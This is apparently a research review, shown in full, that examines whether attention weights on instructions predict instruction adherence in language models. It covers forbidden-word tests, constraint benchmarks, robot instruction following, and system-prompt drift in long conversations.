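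The hypothesis predicts this result, which appeared on both benchmarks in two ordinary but very small chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The attention analysis does not include Llama-3-8B, the model with the 16-point drop. Li and colleagues call lower attention "predictive" of these failures, but they report no correlation coefficient or significance test, so the strength of the prediction is unknown. The averages could differ even if the prediction were very weak. Suppose the drop in attention averaged 0.004 in the failures and 0.003 in the improvements, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in each group. A randomly chosen failure would then have a larger drop than a randomly chosen improvement only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

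The general drop could also come from dilution of attention alone, because the reasoning lengthens the context. Dilution would explain the larger drop in failures only if the text was longer in those cases, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and adherence. The length of the answer is harder to rule out. An unrequested explanation lengthens the answer, which dilutes attention to the prompt, and it may also break a constraint.

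The model may also take the constraint from its own reasoning. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning repeats that the answer should avoid commas. If a model then attends to its own reminder instead of the original wording, measured attention drops, because the measure covers only tokens in the prompt. This could happen even when the answer follows the rule.

The scoring raises a further doubt. Another example asks for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude's poem has no commas, but the response counts as a failure because the reasoning before the poem contains them. If many of the failures were like this, then in some of the cases where reasoning "hurt", the model did not neglect the instruction in its answer.

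To be useful, attention would also have to match or beat simpler predictors. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to decide whether a given prompt called for reasoning. The classifiers' accuracy was usually between 0.75 and 0.92, and using one raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%. The classifiers don't need the model's attention weights, and nobody has tested whether adding them would improve accuracy.

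### Forbidden words

A much larger test of a single instruction gave the opposite result. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied what happens when a prompt forbids the obvious answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of modest size, and 2,500 prompts that each asked for a one-word answer. The prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, creative completions and surreal scenes. Another language model answered every question without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the questions for which its answer matched.

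Some words are harder to avoid than others. Rana calls the model's probability of answering with the word when nothing forbids it the semantic pressure, P₀. It is a sum over the different spellings of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". Rana then added the instruction, drew 16 answers to each prompt, and counted how many contained the forbidden word:

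| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve fitted to all 40,000 answers summarises the trend:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This gives 5% at a pressure of 0 and 45% at a pressure of 1. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it, so something else, such as attention, could explain why one prompt fails and another with the same pressure succeeds.

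To compare attention, Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The 40,000 sampled answers play no part in this comparison, since all 16 answers to a prompt start from the same attention weights. Rana measured the attention mass from the position just before the answer, averaged over heads and layers. These are the values for the 438 failures and 465 successes at the highest pressure:

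| Tokens | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The differences are tiny, and they are hard to interpret as neglect or obedience because it isn't obvious whether attention to the forbidden word should help or hurt. The model needs the word to know what to avoid, but reading it may also prompt the model to say it. One might therefore expect the model to use the word more often when it draws more attention than "Do not".

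That pattern appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. About 2,296 prompts had the pattern, and 24% of them failed, compared with 32% of the roughly 204 prompts without it. Using the pattern to predict violations would therefore work slightly worse than ignoring it.

In the first version of the paper, Rana measured how common each sign was among failures only and did not make this comparison. That version also contained several technical errors, including a faulty pressure measure and a patching procedure that reused altered data. Rana corrected them and reran all the experiments.

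A small sample doesn't explain the null result. With this many prompts, even the three-point difference in the warning sign is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it goes in the wrong direction. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only one model, one type of instruction and one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about a constraint that applies throughout a long text.

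### Where failures and successes separate

Since attention looked the same in failures and successes, Rana looked for a difference elsewhere with the logit lens, which converts the vector after an earlier layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had a probability near zero in both failures and successes. The probabilities diverged from layer 22. In high-pressure successes, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, while in high-pressure failures it kept rising to 0.86. Without the instruction, the two groups ended at 0.93 and 0.94, so they differed only in how they responded to the instruction.

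Rana also split the word's raw score into the amounts that each attention and MLP component contributes. In the last layer, with the instruction present and pressure high, the figures were:

| Component | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| MLP | +12.4 | +9.7 |

In both the successes and the failures, attention pushed against the forbidden word and the MLP pushed towards it. Attention pushed slightly harder in the successes, by 0.4, while the MLP pushed much harder in the failures, by 2.8. So the model can process the instruction and still fail because its tendency to produce the word is stronger.

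Rana tested this further with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another to see what changes. The test used 250 prompts, half of them failures. Rana ran the model with the instruction and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at the last position after that layer with the vector from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In the successes, it raised the probability by up to 0.07 after layer 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27.

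Replacing the vector at layer 27 has to restore the answer that the model gives without the instruction, because only the conversion into probabilities follows that layer. But when the vector at layer 25 was replaced with one from a run without the instruction, the model still suppressed the word almost as strongly as before. The last two layers must have restored most of the suppression, and only attention can have brought them the information from other positions.

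Attention is therefore necessary for compliance in this experiment, even though its average weight doesn't predict compliance. The two findings are compatible if compliance depends on a few late heads whose weights barely affect the average, or if the heads deliver the same information each time and the MLPs respond to it differently. Replacing the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so the effect is probably spread over several layers. Rana did not patch individual heads.

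In the failures, patching had the opposite effect. Removing the instruction's trace from the late layers lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely. The patched sample overstates how often this happens. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each pressure range, so a fifth of the patched failures had a pressure below 0.2, compared with a tenth of all failures. Those are the prompts where naming the word raises its probability most, by 0.41 on average.

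Across all prompts, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana recommends monitoring this change in probability instead of attention. The change is a better sign than attention, but the comparison is not entirely fair. A failure is by definition a case in which the word's probability ended up high, so the probability is nearly the same thing as the outcome that attention had to predict.

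### A robot that reaches for the wrong object

Models that control robots can also fail to follow instructions, and average attention has not predicted when they will, either. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will look and how a robot should move. Such models tend to repeat what they did in training. If they always picked up the white shoe in a certain scene, they may do so again when told to pick up the brown one.

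The model receives its instruction through cross-attention, in which the patches of the camera image attend to the words. This attention is divided only among the words and a token for the robot's position, not the image. In a chat model, by contrast, attention is divided among the instruction and everything else in the prompt.

Ji and colleagues measured the attention mass from all 80 patches of the main camera image to the words, such as "brown", that distinguish an instruction from the others for the same scene. They averaged this over 24 heads in each of 30 layers at the first step of the model's computation, then compared it with the share of 20 attempts in which the robot grasped and held the right object.

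The Spearman correlation between attention and success was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.250 to 0.212. The 48 observations behind it cover only 24 instructions from 12 scenes, each counted once for the original model and once for a version trained to follow instructions. The full panel had 36 instructions, but some did not contain a word that set them apart. The interval makes a strong correlation unlikely but does not rule out a weak one, and Ji and colleagues say that the result does not establish independence.

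Averaging over all patches may also have hidden a link between attention and success. In a similar set of scenes, about 66 of the 80 patches showed only background, and a patch of bare table has no obvious reason to attend to "brown". Ji and colleagues therefore also measured whether patches of the right object attended to the distinguishing words more than patches of the other objects did. Training strengthened this preference, but its correlation with success across instructions was again close to zero in layers 1 to 10, at −0.021.

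Training can evidently improve instruction following whether attention to the distinguishing words rises, falls or stays about the same. On the full panel, training raised the success rate from 7% to 45%, while the attention mass on these words hardly changed. In a larger set of scenes, a version trained for longer gave them 21% less attention than the original model. A different training method, tested on other scenes, increased both attention and success.

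How clearly the image vectors indicated the right object did change. Ji and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the instructed object from these vectors, and its accuracy correlated with success at about 0.32 within each version. This correlation is higher than the one for attention, but with so few scenes it isn't statistically significant either. They also amplified the part of the vectors that depends on the instruction, without any retraining, which raised the success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. The instruction had apparently affected the original model's vectors, but too weakly to override its habitual behavior. This resembles Rana's account of the word "Paris".

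### A scrambled message

A model can also attend strongly to text that has no effect. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and broke the tool so that every command failed. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted a message and observed whether the model kept trying or gave up.

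They compared five messages with no message. Two offered technical advice and two offered reassurance, including permission to stop. One message of each kind used the first person and the other was an impersonal system notice. The fifth contained the words of the first-person reassurance in random order. The word counts in this table are simple counts of the published messages:

| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Tasks given up |
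|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Scrambled reassurance | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model gave up on 4 tasks (8%), the same number as with no message. When the same words were in their proper order, they received less attention, but the model gave up on 18 tasks (36%). Since the two messages contain identical words, neither length nor vocabulary can explain the difference. This shows that a large attention mass does not imply a large effect on behaviour.

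Santana and Vico go further and argue that more surprising wording receives more attention. Length explains the order of the four coherent messages equally well, because the longer ones received more attention. They describe the figures as mean weights, but the figures must be sums, because a mean of 0.427 over several dozen tokens would add up to far more than the maximum of 1. Attention per word is similar for the four coherent messages, at 0.010 to 0.012, and higher only for the scrambled one, at 0.015.

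The experiment also doesn't directly test instruction adherence. "You can stop if you want" gives permission, so continuing doesn't violate it, and the scrambled text contains no instruction to follow. The attention figures cover 36 of the 50 tasks and only the last of the model's 32 layers. Of those layers, 24 use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and lacks the usual softmax weights. Information from the message could have passed through them without appearing in the figures.

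### Can the differences in design explain the split?

The four experiments share the word "attention" and not much else:

| Study | Tokens | Heads and layers | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | All constraints in the prompt | All heads, each layer and the average | Whole answer | Change in constraints satisfied when the model reasons first |
| Rana | Forbidden word, "Do not", question | All heads, each layer and the average | Just before the answer | Forbidden word appears or not |
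| Ji and colleagues | Words that distinguish the instruction | All heads and layers | First computation step | Robot grasps the right object |
| Santana and Vico | Whole message | All heads in one layer | Latest 50 tokens | Model gives up |

The source of the variation in attention may matter most. Li and colleagues compared two runs whose contexts differed by a whole passage of reasoning, which can greatly change the attention to each constraint token. Rana's prompts were short and all used the same template, so attention to the instruction may have varied too little between them to predict much. The positive result might then reflect differences in text length, and the negative result might occur because length was nearly constant. A fairer test would take long answers of equal length to prompts of equal length, and check whether answers with more attention to the constraint follow it more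 often.

Models also fail differently on forbidden answers and length limits. A model that says "Paris" or picks the usual shoe seems to have processed the instruction but followed a stronger habit. More attention to the instruction would not necessarily have prevented the failure, and Qi and colleagues have documented failures in which attention to the constraints was high. No strong habit opposes a particular word count, but the model has to take the limit into account over hundreds of steps, so a lapse of attention at the wrong moment could plausibly cause a violation. If this is right, attention should predict adherence better for length limits than for forbidden answers. Li and colleagues' data cover both kinds of constraint, but their attention results pool all the constraints in a prompt.

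Differences in when attention was measured could produce a similar split. Rana measured it from a single position, at the end of the prompt. By then, other tokens may already carry the instruction's information, so the last position needn't attend to the instruction directly. Li and colleagues averaged attention over the whole answer, so their measure depends less on any one step.

All four studies average over heads, so none of them can exclude a link that exists in only a few heads. Rana found almost no signal in this average, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues' probe, which treats each head separately, was good at predicting whether a word would have the required first letter. The two tasks are similar, since both require a single word that meets a restriction a program can check.

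Training such a probe on Rana's 2,500 prompts would show whether the averaging hid a signal. The probe would have to be tested on new prompts and predict adherence better than semantic pressure alone does, because it could otherwise succeed by recognising questions with an obvious answer. As with the earlier probe, a high score would still not mean that more attention is associated with better adherence.

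## Can more attention to an instruction go with a worse answer?

A model can return exactly three bullet points, as instructed, and pass a test of instruction adherence while getting a report's main finding wrong. Qi and colleagues instead added constraints to tasks and checked only whether the model still solved the task. In their maths experiments, attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones.

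### Constraints that should cost nothing

Qi and colleagues start with tasks that a model solves when there are no constraints. They append five constraints that the model's correct solution already met and run the model again. Their measure is

SustainScore = tasks solved with the constraints / tasks solved without them

The model has already produced an answer that is correct and meets every constraint, so it should be able to score 100%, but none of the 21 models did. These are some of the results in per cent, with each model's IFEval score for comparison. The multi-hop questions require a model to combine several facts.

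| Model | IFEval | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, but it failed 15% of the multi-hop questions it had previously answered correctly. A high IFEval score does not guarantee a high SustainScore. GLM-Z1-32B scored only three points below Claude on IFEval, but just 38% of its working programs still worked, compared with 93% of Claude's.

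Some of the failures are errors of reasoning. Claude had to add up three people's crabs in an answer of at least 18 sentences with clear headings. It correctly worked out the three numbers as 40, 36 and 46, but gave their sum as 86 instead of 122 and then wrote a paragraph confirming the result. Other failures are errors of form. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a given name and include the word "close" in a function or variable name. It added "close" to the given name, so a test that calls the function by its original name would fail even though the logic was right. Mistakes like this may be one reason the scores for code are so low.

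A longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself, so Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems to make them as long as the constrained versions without adding any information. With the longer wording, six models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their correct answers. The average was 94.6%, compared with 89.4% with the constraints, so rewording alone produced about half of the loss, although the researchers call its effect negligible. This loss is to be expected, because the test includes every task that the model solved once, even if only just, and almost any change to the prompt will make the model fail some of them. The remaining loss of about five percentage points is a better estimate of the constraints' effect in maths. There is no such estimate for code or multi-hop questions, where the losses were usually larger.

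Rearranging or rewording the prompt did not reliably help either. The loss persisted in most models when the constraints came before the task, and when the prompt included an instruction to put a correct solution first. Telling GLM-Z1-32B to think first and then meet the constraints lowered its score from 89.9% to 77.9%.

A test with required keywords gives the clearest sign that these models were not simply neglecting their instructions. Eight models attempted maths problems while including between 1 and 16 keywords. On average, they satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only about 84% of the problems. The first five keywords caused most of the decline in problems solved.

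SustainScore doesn't measure whether a model follows constraints, so a correct answer that ignores all of them gets full credit. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers trained on maths by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), scored 95.8% on the maths tasks but only 52.8% on IFEval. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the same model family, scored 92.8% and 87.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to constraints, but a model that ignores constraints would produce the same pattern. Ignoring constraints can't be the whole explanation, because AceReason-Nemotron-14B, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored well on both tests.

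### Higher attention in the failures

To look for a mechanism, Qi and colleagues computed the Constraint Attention Score in the last four layers. The score is based on the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention. It is the constraint tokens' share of that set divided by their share of the context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are equally common in the set and in the context.

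Qi and colleagues compared successful and failed maths answers from seven models. The score was higher for the failures at most steps. It rose in both groups as the answer went on, but more steeply in the failures, so the gap was widest near the end. They suggest that too much attention to the constraints may interfere with the reasoning, but they did not test this by changing attention weights. They also report no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how well the score would separate good answers from bad ones.

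More attention to an instruction could also be a result of the failure. A model that is stuck on a problem may attend to the constraints again because the text it has written so far is of little use. Attention seems to change with progress on a task. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) measured how widely attention was spread over the course of 274 correct answers from reasoning models. The spread stayed high until a model first reached a correct intermediate answer, then fell sharply. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) found that attention from the answer back to the reasoning was irregular and fragmented in most wrong answers to GSM8K's maths problems.

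A related pattern appears even when the prompt contains no added constraints. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much last-layer attention the answer tokens gave to the beginning of the answer on GSM8K. When the model had first restated the question, the average was 0.137 for correct answers and 0.105 for wrong ones. When it had not, the averages were 0.133 and 0.099. Attention weights add up to 1, so the wrong answers gave more attention to everything else combined, including the question. Chuang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in summaries, where heavy attention to the model's own text was a warning sign. A plausible explanation is that in a maths problem the model's own text contains the intermediate results it needs next, while a summary needs facts that are only in the source.

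The order of events would help to tell cause from effect. If excess attention made Claude add the crabs wrongly, attention to the constraints should have been high before the sum, not only after it. The gap appears near the end of the answers, which fits somewhat better with attention being a result of the error, since many reasoning errors occur earlier. But mistakes in the final format happen at the very end, and heavy attention to the requirements for 18 sentences and clear headings could easily cause one. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would also help. Qi and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which gives one answer per prompt, so their successes and failures come from different problems with different constraints.

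### What length and layers do to the score

Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, *BARREL* (2025) found this in all five models tested, and one, QwQ-32B, wrote 136.5% more tokens when it was wrong. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items in lists too long for them to count reliably. The median length of their reasoning was about 2,100 tokens for correct answers and 2,700 for wrong numbers.

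Such differences matter because the Constraint Attention Score tends to rise as an answer gets longer. Suppose a 200-token prompt has 50 constraint tokens, the correct answer has 300 tokens and the wrong one has 600. Suppose also that constraint tokens always make up a quarter of the set that holds half of the attention:

| Point in the answer | Score, correct answer | Score, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
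| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| End | 2.50 | 4.00 |

Both scores rise, the wrong answer's rises faster, and the gap is widest at the end. This matches the published pattern, but in this example it comes from length alone. The example assumes that the answers are compared at the same fraction of their length. Comparing them at the same step number would remove this effect, but only long answers would contribute to the last steps, and those probably come from the harder problems. The figure of a quarter is also an assumption, and the effect would be smaller if attention to the constraints decreased as the text grew. Plotting the undivided share for answers of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

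Attention sinks can raise the score as well as reduce it to 0. If more than half of a head's attention goes to a full stop inside a constraint, the head gets the highest possible score, which is 10 when 50 of the 500 tokens in the context are constraint tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sinks in the prompt concentrate attention on a few tokens without ensuring that the model uses the context. A high constraint score could therefore come partly from punctuation.

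The result may also be specific to the last four layers. In Li and colleagues' experiments on written reasoning, the drop in attention to the constraints was clearest in the early and middle layers. For the final layer, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* that hallucinated responses tended to go with tokens that attended too much to themselves, or with attention spread thinly over the earlier text, so late layers don't always show more concentrated attention to the prompt when an answer is wrong.

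### Why both signs can be right

Li and colleagues linked lower attention to broken constraints, and Qi and colleagues linked higher attention to unsolved tasks. Both can be true of the same answers. Here is an invented example that matches the averages of the keyword test:

| Answers | Keyword constraints satisfied | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Half with more attention to the keywords | 98% | 75% |
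| Half with less attention to the keywords | 90% | 93% |
| All | 94% | 84% |

More attention to the instruction's keywords goes with higher adherence but lower correctness. This would happen if attention to the keywords reduced attention to the problem. Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts the same harm when someone steers attention too strongly.

The opposite signs could also result from how the two studies measured attention. Li and colleagues used the average weight per constraint token, which tends to fall as the context grows, while the Constraint Attention Score tends to rise. If failed answers were longer in both experiments, the same attention weights could look like neglect of the constraint on one measure and fixation on it on the other. Recording both measures and both outcomes for one set of answers would distinguish these explanations and require no new method.

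### Filling in a missing sentence

There is much less evidence for open-ended writing than for maths problems, which have one right answer. The most detailed study uses a diffusion language model, which is an unusual kind. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) gave 1,000 five-sentence stories, each missing its third sentence, to DiffuGPT-M.

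A diffusion language model starts with blanks where the new text should go, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats this, here over 64 steps. Each position can draw on text to its right as well as its left, so the model could use the end of the story when filling the gap. An ordinary model writes from left to right and produces each word in a single step, so a researcher can examine what it attended to at that step. A diffusion model forms the sentence over many steps, and the importance of a context word can change between them.

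Aswal and Hudelot measured importance with a version of integrated gradients instead of attention weights. At each of 32 steps, they estimated how much the surrounding sentences raised the probability of the words the model had chosen so far. They judged quality by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the new sentence shares with the original.

The amount of attribution to the context did not separate the better half of the stories from the worse half. The AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.533 at every step and never differed significantly from chance. With all steps pooled, the correlation between attribution and ROUGE-1 was 0.013. The balance between left and right context made no difference either.

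When Aswal and Hudelot computed the correlation separately for each step, it was close to zero at first and grew later. They conclude that reliance on the context predicts quality once the sentence has taken shape. Early steps do have little to measure, since only 124 of the 1,000 stories had any settled words in the gap at the first step. But the late correlation is hard to reconcile with their other test, which gave an AUROC of 0.486 at the last step, slightly below chance. A few stories with extreme values can raise a correlation without changing how the two halves compare, so the late correlation looks like weak support for the hypothesis.

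The choice of target had a much larger effect. When Aswal and Hudelot measured attribution to the words of the original sentence instead of the model's own, the pooled correlation rose from 0.013 to 0.197, and the correlation was present from the first step. They suspect this is an artefact. If the model's sentence resembles the original, the original's words also get a stronger gradient signal, regardless of how much the model used the context. Any study that scores quality against a reference text and measures importance for that same text could have this problem.

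ROUGE-1 is also a poor measure of whether a sentence suits a story. The average score was 0.21 in the attribution analysis and about 0.12 in the paper's general results, so a typical infill shared one or two words in ten with the original. Many different third sentences could be just as good as the original. In a comparison of 20 models, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports that the strongest rank correlation between any word-overlap measure and any rating of narrative quality was 0.141. The null result might therefore reflect a bad quality score. DiffuGPT-M is also very small by current standards, with 355 million parameters.

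A second experiment avoids the problem with ROUGE-1 because its answers are either right or wrong. A version of DiffuGPT-M trained on logic puzzles had to follow a chain of stated facts and ignore irrelevant ones. The share of positive attribution that fell on the correct chain was 0.150 above chance for the 286 correct answers and 0.138 above chance for the 69 wrong ones, which is not a significant difference. The model apparently picked out the relevant facts about as well when it answered wrongly.

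### Summaries and dialogue

The best evidence for a positive link in longer texts comes from summaries, but it covers only one part of quality, whether the source supports each sentence. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues had two models summarise medical dialogues and radiology findings. For each word of a summary, they averaged attention over all heads and layers, added it up within each source sentence and kept the largest total. A high value means attention was concentrated on one source sentence. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the source supported each summary sentence.

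This score predicted support with an AUROC of 0.767 in HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained on medical data. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of its sentences raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. In Qwen3-8B, a general model, the AUROC was only 0.586, even though Yan and colleagues chose the best of six ways to combine the words' scores for each model. Without that choice, it would have been 0.518. They attribute the difference between the models to medical training, but the architectures also differ. Simply comparing the meaning of the summary and source, without using attention, worked about as well for the medical model (0.764) and better for the general one (0.697).

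Position in the summary could account for part of the link. Attention to the source tends to decrease as a summary gets longer, and the end of a summary is often its least reliable part. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that, in one set of summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the faithfulness score was 0.80 for the first fifth of the output and 0.63 for the last. A study that pools early and late sentences could therefore find a correlation even if attention made no difference at any position.

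Research on rated relevance is scarcer still. In *Pretrained Language Models for Dialogue Generation with Multiple Input Sources* (2020), people rated how relevant chatbots' replies were to the conversation so far. The chatbots attended separately to the conversation and to a description of the speaker's persona, then combined the results. Giving the two sources equal weight worked about as well as other methods in short conversations but worse in long ones. The paper's explanation is that averaging diluted the influence of each word in a long history. Because the study compares designs, it doesn't show whether a given chatbot's replies were more relevant when it attended more to the conversation, and there seems to be no published test of that in a current chat model.

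## Does fading attention explain why models drift from their instructions?

Developers usually put a chatbot's standing instructions, such as "Always reply in French", in a system prompt, text that comes before the user's first message. The system prompt stays in the model's input for the whole conversation, yet models follow it less reliably as the conversation grows. Researchers call this instruction drift. An obvious explanation is that each new message draws some of the model's attention away from the system prompt. If so, attention to the system prompt and adherence to it should decline together within a single conversation.

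### How researchers measure drift

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) presents VerIFY, a benchmark for long conversations. The first user message contains an instruction that a program can check, such as to respond in bullet points. Ready-made exchanges then extend the conversation to as many as 50 turns, and a final message tests whether the model still follows the instruction. Half of the final messages are designed to elicit a violation. For example, a model told never to use the word "green" is asked what colour grass is on a sunny day.

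The four models tested, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, complied less with their instructions as conversations grew longer. The 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so drift doesn't require an extremely long input. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow their instructions for longer.

VerIFY supplies the earlier replies, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had a chatbot generate them by talking to a copy of itself. (This is not the team that studied written reasoning.) Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and scored the new answer from 0 to 1. For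 the French instruction, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

Across 200 conversations, the average score of LLaMA2-chat-70B fell from round to round. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by about 10%. LLaMA also began to follow its partner's instruction, which was not in its input and which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

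To look for a cause, Li and colleagues recorded the attention mass on the system prompt in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B. The mass stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They point out that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. Even the evidence for that is indirect, because the adherence scores come from the 70B model and the attention curves from a single head of the 7B model. They didn't check whether the conversations that lost the most attention also drifted the most.

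### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the whole context. A prompt of P tokens followed by t more tokens then has an attention mass of

P / (P + t)

If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, a 100-token system prompt gets 10% of the attention after 900 further tokens and 1% after 9,900. Giving the prompt more weight only delays the decline. If each prompt token gets nine times the weight of any other token, the prompt's share is 50% after 900 further tokens and 8% after 9,900. The ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on the later text is 9P / t, where P and t are their lengths in tokens, so it still halves every time the later text doubles in length.

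The measurements from LLaMA2-7B don't follow this formula. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 300-token reply that began 500 tokens after a 100-token prompt would lower the prompt's share of attention from 17% to 11%, and a message of the same length from the partner would lower it just as much. In the head that Li and colleagues measured, that share barely fell while the model wrote its replies, and the drops came after new messages from the partner.

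Li and colleagues explain this with geometry. In a simplified transformer without MLP layers, the vectors of tokens the model writes stay within a narrow cone set by the system prompt. A user's words can point in new directions and widen the cone. This fits the plateaus and drops in attention, but the theory only describes where the vectors can lie, not how much attention each one gets.

VerIFY provides stronger evidence against a simple effect of length. Robinette and colleagues made three versions of the padding, with the assistant's earlier replies left unchanged, all edited to follow the instruction, or all edited to break it. With 50 turns of questions and answers, the conversations averaged 4,745 tokens when the replies followed the instruction and 4,865 when they broke it. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the instruction's share would differ by less than 3% between the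 two. Yet all four models complied most often after replies that followed the instruction, and much less often after replies that broke it.

The models seem to imitate the earlier replies, so drift could reinforce itself. One English reply in a conversation that should be in French makes the next English reply more likely. Imitation could also explain how LLaMA picked up its partner's instruction. Attention may still play a role, since the earlier replies may draw it away from the instruction, much as competing statements did in Liu's tests. But two conversations of nearly the same length can produce very different amounts of drift.

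Length may still matter. Fifty unedited turns of everyday dialogue came to 2,787 tokens, compared with 4,693 for the questions and answers, and three of the four models followed the instruction more often after the dialogue. Gemma2 27B did better after unedited dialogue than after questions and answers that followed the instruction at every turn. Robinette and colleagues think the shorter context is the likely reason, but the two kinds of padding also differ in content.

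### How fast a prompt's influence fades

In a real conversation, two different system prompts lead to different replies, so it's hard to tell whether a later effect comes from the prompt or from the text that the prompt produced. Xiang's comparison of two prompts followed by the same human-written passage avoids this problem, because any difference between the model's vectors must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset and describes its decline with an exponent α:

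offset ∝ t^(−α)

With α = 1, ten times as much text divides the offset by 10, which matches the long-run decline of the prompt's share under even attention. A smaller α means slower forgetting. These are averages over four kinds of prompt pair:

| Model | α in the first layer | α in the last layer measured | Factor by which ten times as much text divides the last-layer offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
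| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.5 |

Beyond the first few layers, α is roughly 0.55 to 0.7 in the trained models, so training makes the effect of a prompt fade faster. The offset between two unrelated sentences starts larger than the offset between similar ones, but it shrinks at almost the same rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two that differed in one word.

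Forgetting is slower in the later layers because of relay, the indirect route through tokens after the prompt. The first layer has only the direct path, which is subject to dilution. New tokens keep absorbing information about the prompt, so the relayed source grows with the text. In the last layer measured in untrained Pythia-160m, α was only 0.01 for the relayed part and 0.68 for the direct part.

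Training weakens relay early on. In Pythia-160m, forgetting sped up between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. Attention sinks did not appear until after step 1,000, so they can't have caused the speedup.

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset for a broad class of transformers. For a model with L layers, the limit is proportional to

P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

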